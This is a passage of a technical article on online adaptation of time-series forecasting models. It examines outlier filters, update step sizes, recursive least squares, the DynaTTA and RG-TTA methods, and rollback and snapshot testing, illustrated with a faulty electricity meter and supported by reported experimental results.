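where e_h is the error at step h and S_h is the variance that the Kalman filter expects for it. If the expected variances are right, the score averages 96. If the errors are also normally distributed and independent of each other, only 0.1 percent of labels score above 144.6. The filter clips labels above this limit as a whole and skips those above three times the limit.

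Han and colleagues compared three versions. The *fixed cutoff* checks every label. The *Huber-only* version also runs the martingale alarm from the previous section, and each alarm suspends the check for 50 steps in case the large errors come from real drift. Despite its name, this version does not train with a Huber loss. The *full gate* does the same as the Huber-only version and also makes the adapter learn faster during those 50 steps.

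The table shows results with 5 percent spikes and delayed labels. A run counts as a bad outcome if it diverged or finished with a higher error than the matching run on clean data with the same filter.

| Version | Bad outcomes, of 45 runs | Diverged |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 1 |
| Huber-only | 22 | 2 |
| Full gate | 40 | 2 |
| Fixed cutoff | 18 | 2 |

These counts include even tiny increases in error. Even if a filter completely removed the effect of the spikes, about half of the runs, or 22, would still be slightly worse than their twins by chance, so the sizes of the changes are more informative. Among runs that did not diverge, the average error with the fixed cutoff stayed within 2 percent of the clean twins' on every stream. With the Huber-only version, it ranged from 19 percent lower to 26 percent higher.

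The full gate more than quadrupled the error on ETTm1. It differs from the Huber-only version only in learning faster after an alarm, which is probably why bad outcomes rose from 22 to 40. The alarm goes off in every clean run, so the faster learning often starts without any harmful change, and a spike that arrives during those 50 steps has more influence than usual.

All seven divergences in the table happened on Weather, at the first divergence check, at step 200. The filters did not prevent them, and each filtered version had one more divergence than the unfiltered adapter.

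The cutoff's success also depends on how easy these spikes are to detect. Each spike shifts all 96 values in a label by six units. If the expected error is one unit, this adds 96 × 36 = 3,456 to the score, about eight times the limit for skipping. A single faulty meter reading affects only one of the 96 values. If the other 95 errors are normal and add about 95 to the score, the filter clips the label only if the faulty value is off by more than 7 times the expected error, and skips the label only if it is off by more than 18 times.

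### A third of clean labels treated as spikes

The fixed cutoff clipped or skipped a median of 34 percent of labels on clean streams, although its limit should affect only 0.1 percent. The share was at least 28 percent in all 90 runs, half of which had delayed labels and half immediate ones.

One likely cause is that the limit assumes the 96 errors in a label are independent, although a cold spell can push nearly all of them in the same direction. In the extreme case where all 96 errors are the same multiple z of their expected size, the score is 96z², which exceeds the limit when z is above 1.23 or below −1.23. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens 22 percent of the time.

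Raising the limit helps little. Han and colleagues raised it to a level that only 0.001 percent of labels should exceed, but the filter still acted on 23.5 percent of them. Under the independence assumption, making the standard a hundred times stricter raises the limit only from 145 to 167.

When the adapter works well, ignoring so many good labels reduces accuracy. In the diagnostic version of the test, with immediate labels, the unfiltered adapter beat the frozen model on every stream except Weather. In those 36 clean runs, the fixed cutoff kept a median of 75 percent of the improvement.

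When labels were delayed, the unfiltered adapter did worse than the frozen model in every test, so learning less could help. On clean Weather data with Chronos-2, the cutoff reduced the adapter's error from 5.75 to 0.18, close to the frozen model's 0.16. A filter can therefore look good because it limits how much the adapter worsens the forecasts.

### Filters against longer faults

The fixed cutoff did much worse against level shifts and freezes. The table shows the average error with 5 percent contamination and delayed labels, as a multiple of the clean twin's error.

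| Stream | Level shift, no filter | Level shift, cutoff | Freeze, no filter | Freeze, cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| ETTm1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Weather | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Electricity | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Traffic | 6.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

On every stream except Weather, freezes increased the error by 94 to 727 percent with the cutoff, compared with 11 to 103 percent without a filter. With immediate labels, the increase with the cutoff rose to 172 to 1,376 percent. The error also increased by a larger percentage with the Huber-only version and the full gate than with the unfiltered adapter on all four streams. For level shifts, the cutoff clearly helped only on Traffic.

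Each multiple compares a version's error with the same version's error on clean data, so a filter that lowers the clean error can have a higher multiple without a higher final error. The diagnostic version allows a comparison on a common basis, and it shows that freezes did far more damage with the filter than without it. In the same 36 combinations where the unfiltered adapter had beaten the frozen model on clean data, the unfiltered adapter kept a median of 89 percent of that improvement under freezes. With the cutoff, the adapter was worse than the frozen model by about eight times the original improvement.

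Han and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but it may be how the Kalman filter handles skipped labels. Whenever the filter skips a label, its estimates stay the same while its uncertainty about them grows. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, this uncertainty doubles after about 14 skipped labels and grows a hundredfold after 90. The growing uncertainty raises the expected variance S_h, so the same error gets a lower score and eventually passes the check. By then the filter gives new labels a lot of weight, so it may quickly learn the frozen values. The block of bad labels on ETTh2 lasts 27 days, which is long enough for this to happen.

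If this explanation is right, a cutoff needs a rule for long runs of rejected labels. An operator could stop the uncertainty from growing while the filter rejects labels, but then the adapter would also keep failing to adjust to a real change.

### Would perfect selection be enough?

Researchers can select data perfectly in an experiment where they know which data are normal. Mao, Zhu and colleagues tried this in time-series anomaly detection, where the task is to flag unusual readings instead of forecasting future ones (*When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, preprint, 2026). Their detector learns to reconstruct normal data and flags the readings it reconstructs badly as anomalies. When normal operation changes, the detector has to adapt, but the incoming data also contain the anomalies it should detect.

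The experiment compared the frozen detector with two adaptive versions. A practical version learned only from points whose reconstruction error was below a fixed limit, the 95th percentile on validation data. A version with perfect selection used the benchmark's labels to learn only from normal points. The updates were otherwise the same.

The researchers measured how well each detector ranked anomalies above normal points, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. They counted an increase of more than 0.005 as a clear gain. Nine datasets, four optimiser settings and five random seeds gave 180 comparisons:

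| Result compared with the frozen detector | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Clear gain with both kinds of selection | 27 |
| Clear gain only with perfect selection | 63 |
| Clear gain only with practical selection | 0 |
| No clear gain with either | 90 |

Better selection thus made a real difference in 63 comparisons, but even perfect selection brought no clear gain in half of the comparisons. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. Perfect selection raised the score by an average of 0.45 on GECCO and 0.33 on PUMP, lowered it by 0.09 on Daphnet, and barely changed it on three others. Because results varied this much across only nine datasets, the 50 percent figure reflects the choice of datasets more than adaptation in general.

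In all settings, the updates reduced the reconstruction error they were meant to minimize, but this did not reliably improve the ranking of anomalies. A detector that reconstructs everything better may also reconstruct anomalies better, which makes them harder to tell apart from normal data. Forecasting has less of this problem because the adapter usually trains on the same kind of error used to evaluate it.

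Even so, filtering can't fix a forecasting adapter that makes forecasts worse when it learns from good data. With delayed labels, Han and colleagues' Kalman adapter made forecasts worse even in the clean runs, which had no bad data to filter out.

A filter can also leave the model with only easy examples. If a detector learns only from points it already classifies as normal, it misses those that show how normal operation has changed. CANDI, a method from AAAI 2026, looks for useful examples among normal samples that the detector has wrongly flagged as anomalies. It selects candidates by their anomaly score and their similarity to other data in the detector's internal representation, and it updates only a small added module.

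Mao and colleagues also tested a selector modelled on CANDI in 45 settings. It brought a clear gain in 13, slightly more than the 10 for the simple limit on reconstruction error. Perfect selection brought a clear gain in 12 settings where the CANDI-style selector did not.

For the electricity meter, the corresponding samples are the first readings after the customer switches on the cold store. These readings are correct, but a hard cutoff discards them because their residuals are large. To use CANDI's idea, a forecaster would need evidence other than the size of the residual, such as whether the new load still follows the usual daily pattern. However, readings with a wrong scale factor would also pass that check, because scaling preserves the daily pattern.

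## How large should each update be?

No filter catches every bad reading, so the damage also depends on how far one update moves the adapter. The offset adapter in the earlier examples moves a tenth of the way towards each residual. That tenth is its step size η, and other values are possible:

$$b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(r-b)$$

A larger step size η adapts the forecasts to a real change sooner, but it also passes more of the random noise in the residuals into them. If the noise is independent from hour to hour and has variance σ², the variance of the offset settles at ησ²/(2 − η).

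| Step size | Updates to absorb 90% of a lasting change | Share of the noise variance in the offset | Squared error added by one reading that is 20 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 114 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 5% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 33% | 133 |

The bad reading adds a total of 20 to the forecasts in every row. A large step concentrates that excess in a few forecasts, so squaring gives it more weight.

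For slow drift, the best step size can be calculated. If the load rises by c every hour, the offset lags behind by c/η, so lag and noise together add a squared error of

$$\frac{c^2}{\eta^2} + \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2-\eta}$$

When σ is 5 kilowatt-hours, this is smallest at a step of about 0.07 if c is 0.05, and about 0.31 if c is 0.5. An operator rarely knows c in advance, and c may change.

### The same learning rate on different streams

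Fentazi and colleagues measured how much the choice matters by running simple linear adapters with 12 gradient settings on five streams and two forecasting models, at a horizon of 24 steps. The settings differed in the optimiser, the adapter's inputs and the learning rate, which ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. In each combination of stream and model, between 3 and 11 of the 12 settings diverged. Some of the others finished with errors as high as 10²¹ but did not count as diverged because those errors were finite.

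Some of these failures occurred because the learning rates tested ranged so widely, since plain gradient steps with a rate of 0.1 diverged on every stream. But the highest stable rate also varied greatly between streams. On ETTm1, a rate of 0.01 reduced the error of a frozen linear model from 1.53 to 0.99, while on Electricity even a rate of 0.0001 diverged. On Weather, raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased one adapter's error from 0.70 to about 471,000.

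The counts show that a learning rate tuned on one stream can fail badly on another. They don't measure how often TAFAS or COSA would diverge, because these adapters are stand-ins for the published methods.

The best rate also depends on how old the labels are. The next table shows errors on ETTh2 for an adapter with a slope and an intercept. The frozen model's error was 1.29.

| Learning rate | d = 1 (uses future outcomes) | d = 24 | d = 48 | d = 96 |
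|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| 0.001 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.62 |

The larger rate is clearly better only when the adapter trains on outcomes that have not happened yet. At a label delay of 96 steps, both rates do worse than the frozen model, and the larger one does more harm. In tests by Fentazi and colleagues, the best learning rate fell as the delay grew, probably because part of each residual is temporary. If a cold spell has ended by the time its labels arrive, a large step corrects for conditions that no longer exist.

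### Dividing by the squared input

In the earlier slope example, an input of 10 made the update overshoot, even though the label was correct. A *normalised* update prevents this by dividing the step by the squared input:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{x\,(y-wx)}{\epsilon + x^2}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the label is correct and ε is negligible, the update multiplies the error in the slope by 1 − η, whatever the input. With η = 0.1, the error shrinks by a tenth whether the input is 1 or 10. An adapter with several inputs divides by the sum of their squares.

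Normalisation also reduces the harm from a faulty input. When the sensor reported 10 instead of 1, the ordinary update moved the slope from 1 to −8, whereas the normalised update would have moved it only to 0.91.

It does not protect against a wrong label, because the full error y − wx is still in the numerator. If the input is correctly 1 but the meter records the outcome as 10 instead of 1, either update moves the slope from 1 to 1.9.

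When inputs are small, normalisation can make a wrong label more harmful. If the input is 0.1 and the label is 9 too high, the ordinary update moves the slope by 0.09, while the normalised one moves it by 9. Inputs this small are common in standardised data, where the average is 0. Setting ε to 1 would reduce the normalised step to about 0.09.

Normalised steps also failed in a test without injected faults. On ETTh2 with the linear model, Fentazi and colleagues tried four step sizes from 0.02 to 0.3, and with realistic delays the errors ranged from 8.7 to 103. They argue that no single step size would work, because the adapter's four inputs need different gains. But the smallest step had the lowest error at every delay, so an even smaller one might have done better. On ETTm1, however, a normalised step of 0.02 reduced the linear model's error from 1.53 to 0.65.

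### Limiting the gradient, the number of steps and the distance

A *gradient-norm limit* restricts the size of an update directly. If the gradient g is longer than a chosen limit c, the method shrinks it to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

With ordinary gradient steps, each update then moves the parameters by at most ηc. The broken sensor in the slope example produced a gradient of 90. With c = 1 and η = 0.1, the slope would move by 0.1 instead of 9.

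The limit doesn't change the gradient's direction, so one extreme label can still determine the direction in which a whole batch moves the adapter. Many permitted steps can also add up during a long fault. Over 48 hourly updates, the slope could move by 4.8.

The optimiser Adam has a similar effect, because it divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the tests by Fentazi and colleagues, Adam never diverged, whereas every other optimiser diverged on Electricity. But Adam's errors on Electricity were 10.4 and 7.9 with the two models, higher than the 6.5 from copying the previous day.

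The size of an update also depends on the number of gradient steps. With η = 0.1, 20 steps on the same batch close 88 percent of the gap between the offset and the batch's average residual, so the adapter learns a faulty batch almost completely. *Early stopping* ends training on a batch once the loss stops improving.

RG-TTA, a method from a March 2026 preprint of the same name by Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues, takes between 5 and 25 steps per batch. It stops early after three consecutive steps that each reduce the loss by less than 0.5 percent. In their tests, it used all 25 steps on 49 percent of batches and at most 8 on 12 percent.

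This saves computation on batches the model already fits. But the rule uses the loss on the same batch the model trains on, so the model can keep learning a faulty pattern until it fits that pattern.

An *anchor penalty* instead limits how far the parameters move from a saved state θ\*. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

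The factor β sets the overall strength. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the model's fit to earlier data depends on parameter i, so parameters that mattered more for that data are harder to change.

For a single offset with half the squared error as its loss, the new minimum is

$$b = b^* + \frac{r-b^*}{1+\beta F}$$

Suppose βF is 9 and the anchor b\* stays at 0. A meter that reads 50 too high can then raise the offset only to 5, however long the fault lasts. But the offset also stops at 5 if a cold store really adds 50.

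If the anchor moves to the latest parameters after every batch, this ceiling disappears. The offset then covers a tenth of the remaining distance with each batch, just as it would with a step size of 0.1. Kumar and colleagues use such an anchor, so their penalty slows learning from a long fault but does not limit how much the model eventually learns from it. The penalty made little difference in their tests. On the four ETT streams, RG-TTA's average error was 46.5 with the penalty and 47.1 without it.

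### DynaTTA raises the rate when it detects a shift

Fixed limits on update size stay the same in calm and changing conditions. *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting* (Grover and Etemad, 2025), an ICML workshop paper, presents DynaTTA, which instead changes its learning rate during use.

According to the description by Kumar and colleagues, who implemented the rule themselves, it combines three signals:

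- **Forecast error.** DynaTTA measures how many standard deviations the current error lies from its usual level.
- **Distance from recent inputs.** It compares the network's internal representation of the current input, its *embedding*, with the embeddings of recent inputs.
- **Distance from representative inputs.** It also compares the current embedding with a second stored set, chosen to represent the data more broadly.

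An S-shaped function turns these signals into a target learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.001. DynaTTA then moves the actual rate α a tenth of the way towards this target:

$$\alpha_t = 0.9\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.1\,\alpha_{\text{target}}$$

Suppose a sudden change raises the target from its lowest value to its highest. The rate is 0.00019 after one update, passes the halfway point on the seventh update, and is 90 percent of the way to the new target after 22.

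This delay is useful if the cause is an isolated spike, because one extreme target can raise the rate by only 0.00009. But during a fault that lasts dozens of updates, the rate climbs almost to its maximum. It also stays high for a while after the repair, which should help the adapter unlearn what it learned during the fault.

DynaTTA also has a gate that uses the estimated shift to scale the influence of the learned correction. Grover and Etemad report consistent improvements across datasets and models.

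Fentazi and colleagues ran the public code with realistic label delays. With labels available as soon as they matured, DynaTTA reduced the error on ETTm1 from 1.52 to 0.62, the best result of the four published adapters they tested. It did worse than the frozen model on the other three streams where they ran it, raising the error from 1.37 to 1.49 on ETTh2, from 0.66 to 0.70 on Weather and from 4.76 to 5.46 on Electricity. The increase on ETTh2 was statistically significant for only one of three trained models. These tests cover the whole method, so they do not show how much of the gain or harm came from the variable learning rate.

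### RG-TTA compares new data with old

RG-TTA sets its learning rate by asking how closely a new batch resembles earlier ones. It calculates a similarity s from four comparisons, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|
| Largest gap between the cumulative distributions (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.3 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance, relative to the range of the readings | 0.3 |
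| Distance between five summary features: mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and correlation between neighbouring readings | 0.2 |
| Smaller standard deviation divided by the larger | 0.2 |

RG-TTA takes the highest similarity to any of up to five stored batches and sets

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,[1 + 0.67\,(1-s)]$$

With α₀ = 0.0003, the learning rate is 0.0003 at a similarity of 1, about 0.0004 at 0.5 and about 0.0005 at 0. The highest rate is 1.67 times the lowest, compared with ten times in DynaTTA. RG-TTA also saves earlier versions of the model and reuses them, as described in the next section.

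Kumar and colleagues tested RG-TTA on six real and eight synthetic datasets, with four forecasting models, four horizons and three random seeds. They first trained each model on 720 readings, then gave it up to ten batches of 750 readings, each about a month of hourly data. The methods updated only the output layer. The fixed baseline took 20 gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of 0.0003.

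RG-TTA's MSE was 5.7 percent lower on average than this baseline's, and it was lower in 150 of the 224 combinations of dataset, model and horizon. RG-TTA also took 5.5 percent less time. The benefit varied by stream. RG-TTA's error was 15 percent lower on ETTh2 but 4.5 percent higher on Weather.

RG-TTA's headline figure is less informative. A policy guided by RG-TTA had the lowest error in 156 combinations, or 70 percent. But three of the six policies compared were variants of RG-TTA, so one of them would have had the lowest error in about half the combinations if all six had been equally good. None of the six was a frozen model, so the comparison also doesn't show whether adaptation itself helped or hurt.

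In a smaller set of tests, Kumar and colleagues varied the factor of 0.67. As they raised it from 0 to 1.5, the error fell at every step, by 25.5 percent in total. They attribute this to the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar batches. But a larger factor also raises the average learning rate, and they did not test a higher fixed rate. The original rate of 0.0003 may simply have been too low for streams with only ten updates. With the factor at 0, which keeps early stopping but removes the variable rate, the error was 3.6 percent higher than with fixed adaptation.

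DynaTTA's smoothing was a disadvantage on such short streams. Its learning rate stayed below the baseline's 0.0003 for the first five or six batches, and its average error on the ETT data was 72.4, compared with 52.5 for the baseline. Kumar and colleagues point out that DynaTTA was designed for hundreds of small updates. They also applied its rule to the output layer instead of the original adapters, so they did not test the complete method.

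### Unfamiliar data can be a fault

Both DynaTTA and RG-TTA learn faster when the data look unfamiliar. That suits drift, but a sensor fault also makes the data look unfamiliar.

Suppose a load swings smoothly between 60 and 140 kilowatt-hours each day. If every reading in a new batch is 50 higher, the batch's similarity to a normal one is about 0.65, so RG-TTA raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00037. It makes the same change whether a cold store has added to the load or the meter reads 50 too high. If the meter instead sticks at 140, the similarity falls to about 0.34 and the rate rises to 0.00043, so RG-TTA would learn faster from the stuck meter than from the real change in load.

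DynaTTA has the same problem, because wrong labels increase the forecast error and faulty inputs can move the embeddings. Its wider range of learning rates could make the problem worse.

Judging by their formulas, these rules would increase the damage from faults, but the tests described here did not give either method faulty sensor data. The closest test used a synthetic series with a sudden shock followed by a recovery, on which raising RG-TTA's factor from 0 to 1.5 reduced the error by 31 percent. But the shock was a real change in the simulated process, and the forecasts were scored against it. When a meter is broken, a forecast that matches its readings is wrong about the actual load.

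In the spike test by Han and colleagues, a related rule that sped up learning after each alarm nearly doubled the number of bad outcomes when labels were bad. That rule used a martingale alarm and a Kalman filter, so the effect may not be the same size in DynaTTA or RG-TTA.

### Recursive least squares

One learning rate for all parameters is a poor fit when their inputs vary by different amounts. *Recursive least squares* (RLS), a classical method closely related to the Kalman filter, calculates a separate gain for each coefficient from the inputs so far. When a label y arrives for the input vector x, it first calculates the gains:

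$$g = \frac{Px}{\lambda + x^\top P x}$$

It then uses them to correct the coefficients and, last, to update the uncertainty:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + (y - x^\top w)\,g$$

$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{P - g\,x^\top P}{\lambda}$$

The vector w contains the coefficients, g contains their gains, and the covariance matrix P describes the uncertainty in the coefficients. The *forgetting factor* λ works as in the Kalman filter and gives an effective memory of 1/(1 − λ) samples, or 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

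With a single constant input of 1, the gain settles at 1 − λ, so a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9 reproduces the offset adapter's step of 0.1. At λ = 1, the filter weights all samples equally, and its gain shrinks towards zero as they accumulate.

As with normalised updates, an extreme input cannot cause an overshoot, but a wrong label still enters with its full error.

The forgetting factor creates another danger, called *wind-up*. If an input stays at zero, the filter gets no information about that input's coefficient, but the last calculation still divides the uncertainty by λ. With λ = 0.99, the uncertainty doubles after 69 updates and grows a thousandfold after 687.

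A meter stuck on one value can cause this. The filters of Fentazi and colleagues use four inputs: the frozen model's forecast, a constant 1, the latest reading minus the average of the last day, and the value from the previous day minus that same average. Once the meter has repeated the same value for a full day, the last two inputs are zero.

The gain can then become very large when a small nonzero input returns. For a single input of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 10,000, the gain is about 50, so a label error of 1 changes the coefficient by about 50. The next input of 1 would then shift the forecast by about 50.

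To prevent wind-up, Fentazi and colleagues limit the *trace* of P, the sum of its diagonal entries, so that these entries average at most 10. In the single-input example, capping the uncertainty at 10 would reduce the gain from 50 to 0.1.

On the streams with 7 or 21 variables, this limit increased the error by at most 2.8 percent. On the wide streams, a filter with λ = 0.999 worked only with the limit. For Electricity, which has 321 variables, the linear model's error was 5.96 with the limit and about 53 million without it. But a filter with λ = 0.995 still reached an error of about 10,500 on the same stream, even with the limit. Taking the median of several filters, which a later section covers, removed these failures.

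RLS has no learning rate, but its forgetting factor λ still needs to suit the stream and the label delay. On ETTh2 with the linear model, λ = 0.99 gave an error of 0.92 when the filter used future outcomes and 4.25 at a delay of 24 steps. With the longer memory of λ = 0.999, the error rose only from 1.00 to 1.17.

That slower filter, with the trace limit, beat the frozen model in all ten combinations at a delay of 24 steps. But the frozen models were easy to improve on because Fentazi and colleagues trained them on only a quarter of each series. When they applied the same filter to models trained with the published methods' own code, it had a higher error than the frozen model on ETTh2 (1.55 against 1.37), Weather (0.70 against 0.66) and, by a tiny margin, Electricity.

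## When should an update be rejected or undone?

Small steps slow the damage from a faulty meter but don't remove it. In the earlier example, a meter that read 50 kilowatt-hours too high for two days raised the adapter's offset from 0 to almost 50. An operator can respond to such an update in four ways:

- **Rejection** discards the new offset before any forecast uses it.
- **Rollback** restores an offset saved earlier, such as the one from the evening before the fault.
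- **A reset to the original model** sets the offset to zero. If the adapter had correctly learned a lasting increase of 30 before the fault, that is lost too.
- **An uncertainty reset** keeps the offset at 50 but makes the adapter respond more strongly to the next labels. In a Kalman filter, this means enlarging the covariance P. Clearing an optimiser's running averages also leaves the parameters unchanged.

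An uncertainty reset speeds up recovery only if the next labels are correct. If they are faulty, it speeds up the damage.

### Training and testing a copy

To reject a bad update in time, an operator can train a copy and keep the current model in use until the copy has passed its tests:

1. **Save the current state.**
2. **Train a copy** on matured labels, leaving out the newest ones.
3. **Test the copy on the labels left out.** Its error should be lower than that of the model in use, and lower than the frozen model's.
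4. **Run both models side by side.** Each hour both make a forecast, but only the forecast from the model in use reaches anyone who acts on it.
5. **Adopt or discard the copy.** If it is better by a margin set in advance, it replaces the model in use. The old state stays on file in case the operator needs it.

Consecutive labels overlap, so training must skip more than the held-out test labels. Suppose the operator tests the copy on the 24 newest matured labels, which belong to forecasts issued 96 to 119 hours ago. The 95 forecasts before those share outcomes with the test labels, so training must skip them too. The newest usable training label then belongs to a forecast issued 215 hours ago, and its last outcome is 119 hours old.

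The copy has therefore learned nothing from the past five days. If the cold store started up three days ago, the test can't show whether the copy handles it. Retraining on all the labels after the test would include the newer readings, but the operator would then adopt an untested model.

Testing copies also uses computation, which is one reason why Wang's trial updates did worse than a simple trigger under a fixed budget.

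### What a snapshot has to contain

A saved state must include everything that affects the next forecast or the next update:

- **Weights.** These are the adapter's parameters, plus any parameters of the forecaster that adaptation changes.
- **Normalisation.** If the saved model expects data with a mean of 100 but the system now uses a mean of 150, a standardised forecast of 0 becomes 150 kilowatt-hours instead of 100.
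- **Optimiser or filter state.** With its usual settings, Adam keeps nine tenths of its average gradient at each step. If the operator restores only the weights, that average still pushes them towards the fault. In a Kalman filter, restored parameters with a large P could change drastically at the next label.
- **Sample buffer.** This holds the recent inputs, forecasts and outcomes that later updates will use.

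Faulty readings left in the buffer can undo a rollback. Suppose the operator restores the clean offset of 0 as soon as a two-day fault of 50 kilowatt-hours ends. Each label that matures over the next 48 hours still contains all 48 faulty readings, so its average residual is 25. If the adapter learns from these labels with a step size of 0.1, its offset rises to 24.8 within two days of the repair. The operator therefore also has to remove the faulty readings from labels that have not yet matured.

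One useful check comes from work on systems for training AI models. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026), a preprint, proposes recording a model's loss on a held-out batch when saving it and computing the loss again after loading. If the two values differ too much, the system falls back to an earlier state. This can reveal an incomplete snapshot, but it does not detect a fault the model had learned before it was saved.

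A single snapshot is not enough to undo a bad update reliably. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020), a paper on fault-tolerant computing, describes systems that keep a chain of saved states because the newest may already be corrupted. Nobody knows in advance which state will work, so recovery can take several attempts. If a model adapts hourly and a bad update takes five days to detect, about 120 hourly snapshots may contain the damage, so the operator also needs some older ones.

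*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026 preprint) recommends testing the recovery procedure before anyone needs it, and notes that some side effects are irreversible. For example, a utility that restores an earlier model can't undo the power purchases it made using the updated model's forecasts.

### Five days to judge 24 forecasts

Running both models side by side gives the fairest comparison, because neither has trained on the outcomes. But the results arrive slowly. With hourly data, a horizon of 96 and no lag in the data pipeline, the evidence builds up as follows:

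| Hours after the copy's first forecast | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | One outcome, for one hour ahead |
| 24 | 300 of the 2,304 outcomes of the first 24 forecasts |
| 96 | The first full label |
| 119 | Full labels for all 24 forecasts |

The last of the 24 forecasts goes out 23 hours after the first and takes another 96 hours to mature, which is 119 hours after the first forecast. A one-day lag in the data raises this to 143 hours.

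The copy has to stay unchanged while it is being tested, or the result will apply to a version that no longer exists. An operator who starts a new copy every day would have about five under test at once.

Even then, 24 full labels are much less evidence than they appear to be. They contain only 119 different readings, 73 of which appear in every label, so one unusual cold spell could decide the comparison.

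Partial labels allow an earlier test, but only of near-term forecasts. After 24 hours, they cover forecasts up to 24 hours ahead but not the other 72 steps. If an adapter has a separate offset for each step, a faulty reading affects its long-range offsets first, so a test on the first day's outcomes could pass a copy whose long-range forecasts the fault has already damaged.

An operator could use the partial labels to reject copies that are clearly bad and wait for full labels before adopting one. But if a real change has just begun, waiting means another five days of forecasts from the old model.

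### When the test readings are wrong

These comparisons all assume the test outcomes are correct. Suppose the meter still reads 50 too high during the test, and the copy has learned an offset of 40 from the same fault. The copy's error against the faulty readings is 10, while the old model's is 50. The copy therefore passes the test, even though its forecasts are 40 above the real load.

Bad readings in the test window can also cause a good update to be rejected. Suppose the cold store has raised the load to a steady 150. The updated copy forecasts 150, while the old model forecasts 145. On 96 correct readings, the copy would have no error. But if the meter drops out twice and reports 0, each dropout gives the copy a squared error of 22,500 and the old model one of 21,025. Over the two dropouts, the copy's squared error is 2,950 higher than the old model's. Over the other 94 hours, it is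 only 2,350 lower, so the copy has the larger total error and is rejected.

Comparing absolute errors would fix this case, because each dropout would then count only 5 against the copy, but it would not fix the first case, where every test reading is wrong in the same direction.

More data from a biased evaluator doesn't correct its bias. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* simulates campaigns of ten candidates each, judged by evaluators biased in favour of new candidates. At a bias of 0.25, a simple acceptance rule adopted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns at each of three sample sizes (5,000, 20,000 and 80,000). A stricter rule adopted none, but at the smallest sample size it had a 66 percent chance of adopting a good update, compared with 100 percent for the simple rule.

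A meter with a wrong scale factor has a bias similar to the one in that simulation, although the simulation isn't about forecasting. The test needs information the fault has not affected, such as readings from a second meter or from a period after an inspection.

### RG-TTA's memory of old models

RG-TTA, the method that adjusts its learning rate to the similarity between new and old data, also keeps a memory of up to five saved models. Kumar and colleagues designed it for conditions that recur, so that the model need not learn them again. For each new batch of 750 readings, it works as follows:

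1. It finds the saved state whose data most resemble the new batch.
2. If the similarity is at least 0.75, it computes that state's loss on the new batch.
3. If this loss is at least 30 percent lower than the current model's, it loads the saved state.
4. It trains the chosen model on the new batch and saves the result. When the memory is full, the oldest state drops out.

Each saved state contains the model weights, the batch's readings and summary features, and the normalisation settings, which Kumar and colleagues call critical to save. Their list does not include the optimiser's state.

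RG-TTA's loss comparison is fair in one respect, since neither model has trained on the new batch. But it only determines which model training starts from. RG-TTA then deploys the newly trained model without testing it on other data, so it has no step that rejects a bad update.

Kumar and colleagues also argue mathematically that a state that passes the loss test is closer than the current model to the best parameters for the batch. They prove that its distance from those parameters is at most √(0.7κ) times the current model's distance, where κ is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. This guarantees that the state is closer only if κ is less than about 1.43, which is a strong assumption even for an output layer. Also, if the batch is faulty, the best parameters for it are wrong for the real load.

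In tests, RG-TTA reloaded a saved state on 159 of 6,672 batches, or 2.4 percent. It beat the fixed baseline on 105 of those batches, or 66 percent, with a median improvement of 10.7 percent. On the other batches, it beat the baseline 57 percent of the time, with a median improvement of 2.6 percent. This difference doesn't isolate the benefit of reloading, because the two groups contain different batches. Switching off the memory had a negligible effect on the overall error.

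Reloads helped on ETTh1 and ETTm1 but raised the error by 47 percent on Weather, where Kumar and colleagues consider the saved states out of date. Their synthetic results are inconsistent, because they say that no reloads occurred on any synthetic stream but also report harm from reloads on one of them.

Expanding the memory to hold ten or more states raised the average error by 13.3 percent in a smaller set of experiments, entirely because of one synthetic stream with recurring conditions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to old states that passed both tests but still made the forecasts worse. One possible reason is that the tests use the batch that has just ended, while the forecast covers what comes next.

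#### Can a state trained on a fault enter the memory?

It can, because RG-TTA saves a state after every batch without checking for anomalies. What happens next depends on the fault.

Suppose the hourly meter reads 50 too high for a whole batch, which covers about a month. After the repair, a normal batch has a similarity of about 0.65 to the faulty one, so RG-TTA would not load the state trained on the fault. It could load a state from before the fault, which would roll back the faulty update. But if the same fault returns later, the state trained on it would closely match the new readings and probably have a much lower loss, so RG-TTA would restore the old error in one step.

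A two-day fault is harder to recognise because it barely changes a month of data. For a load that swings between 60 and 140 kilowatt-hours, the faulty batch's similarity to a normal one stays at about 0.9 or higher. Only the loss test can then prevent the damaged state from being used on a clean batch. RG-TTA tests only the most similar state, so it may also miss a better one.

If a fault lasts for five batches, the memory no longer contains any state from before it. Five batches span about five months of hourly data, but would span five days if the batches were daily.

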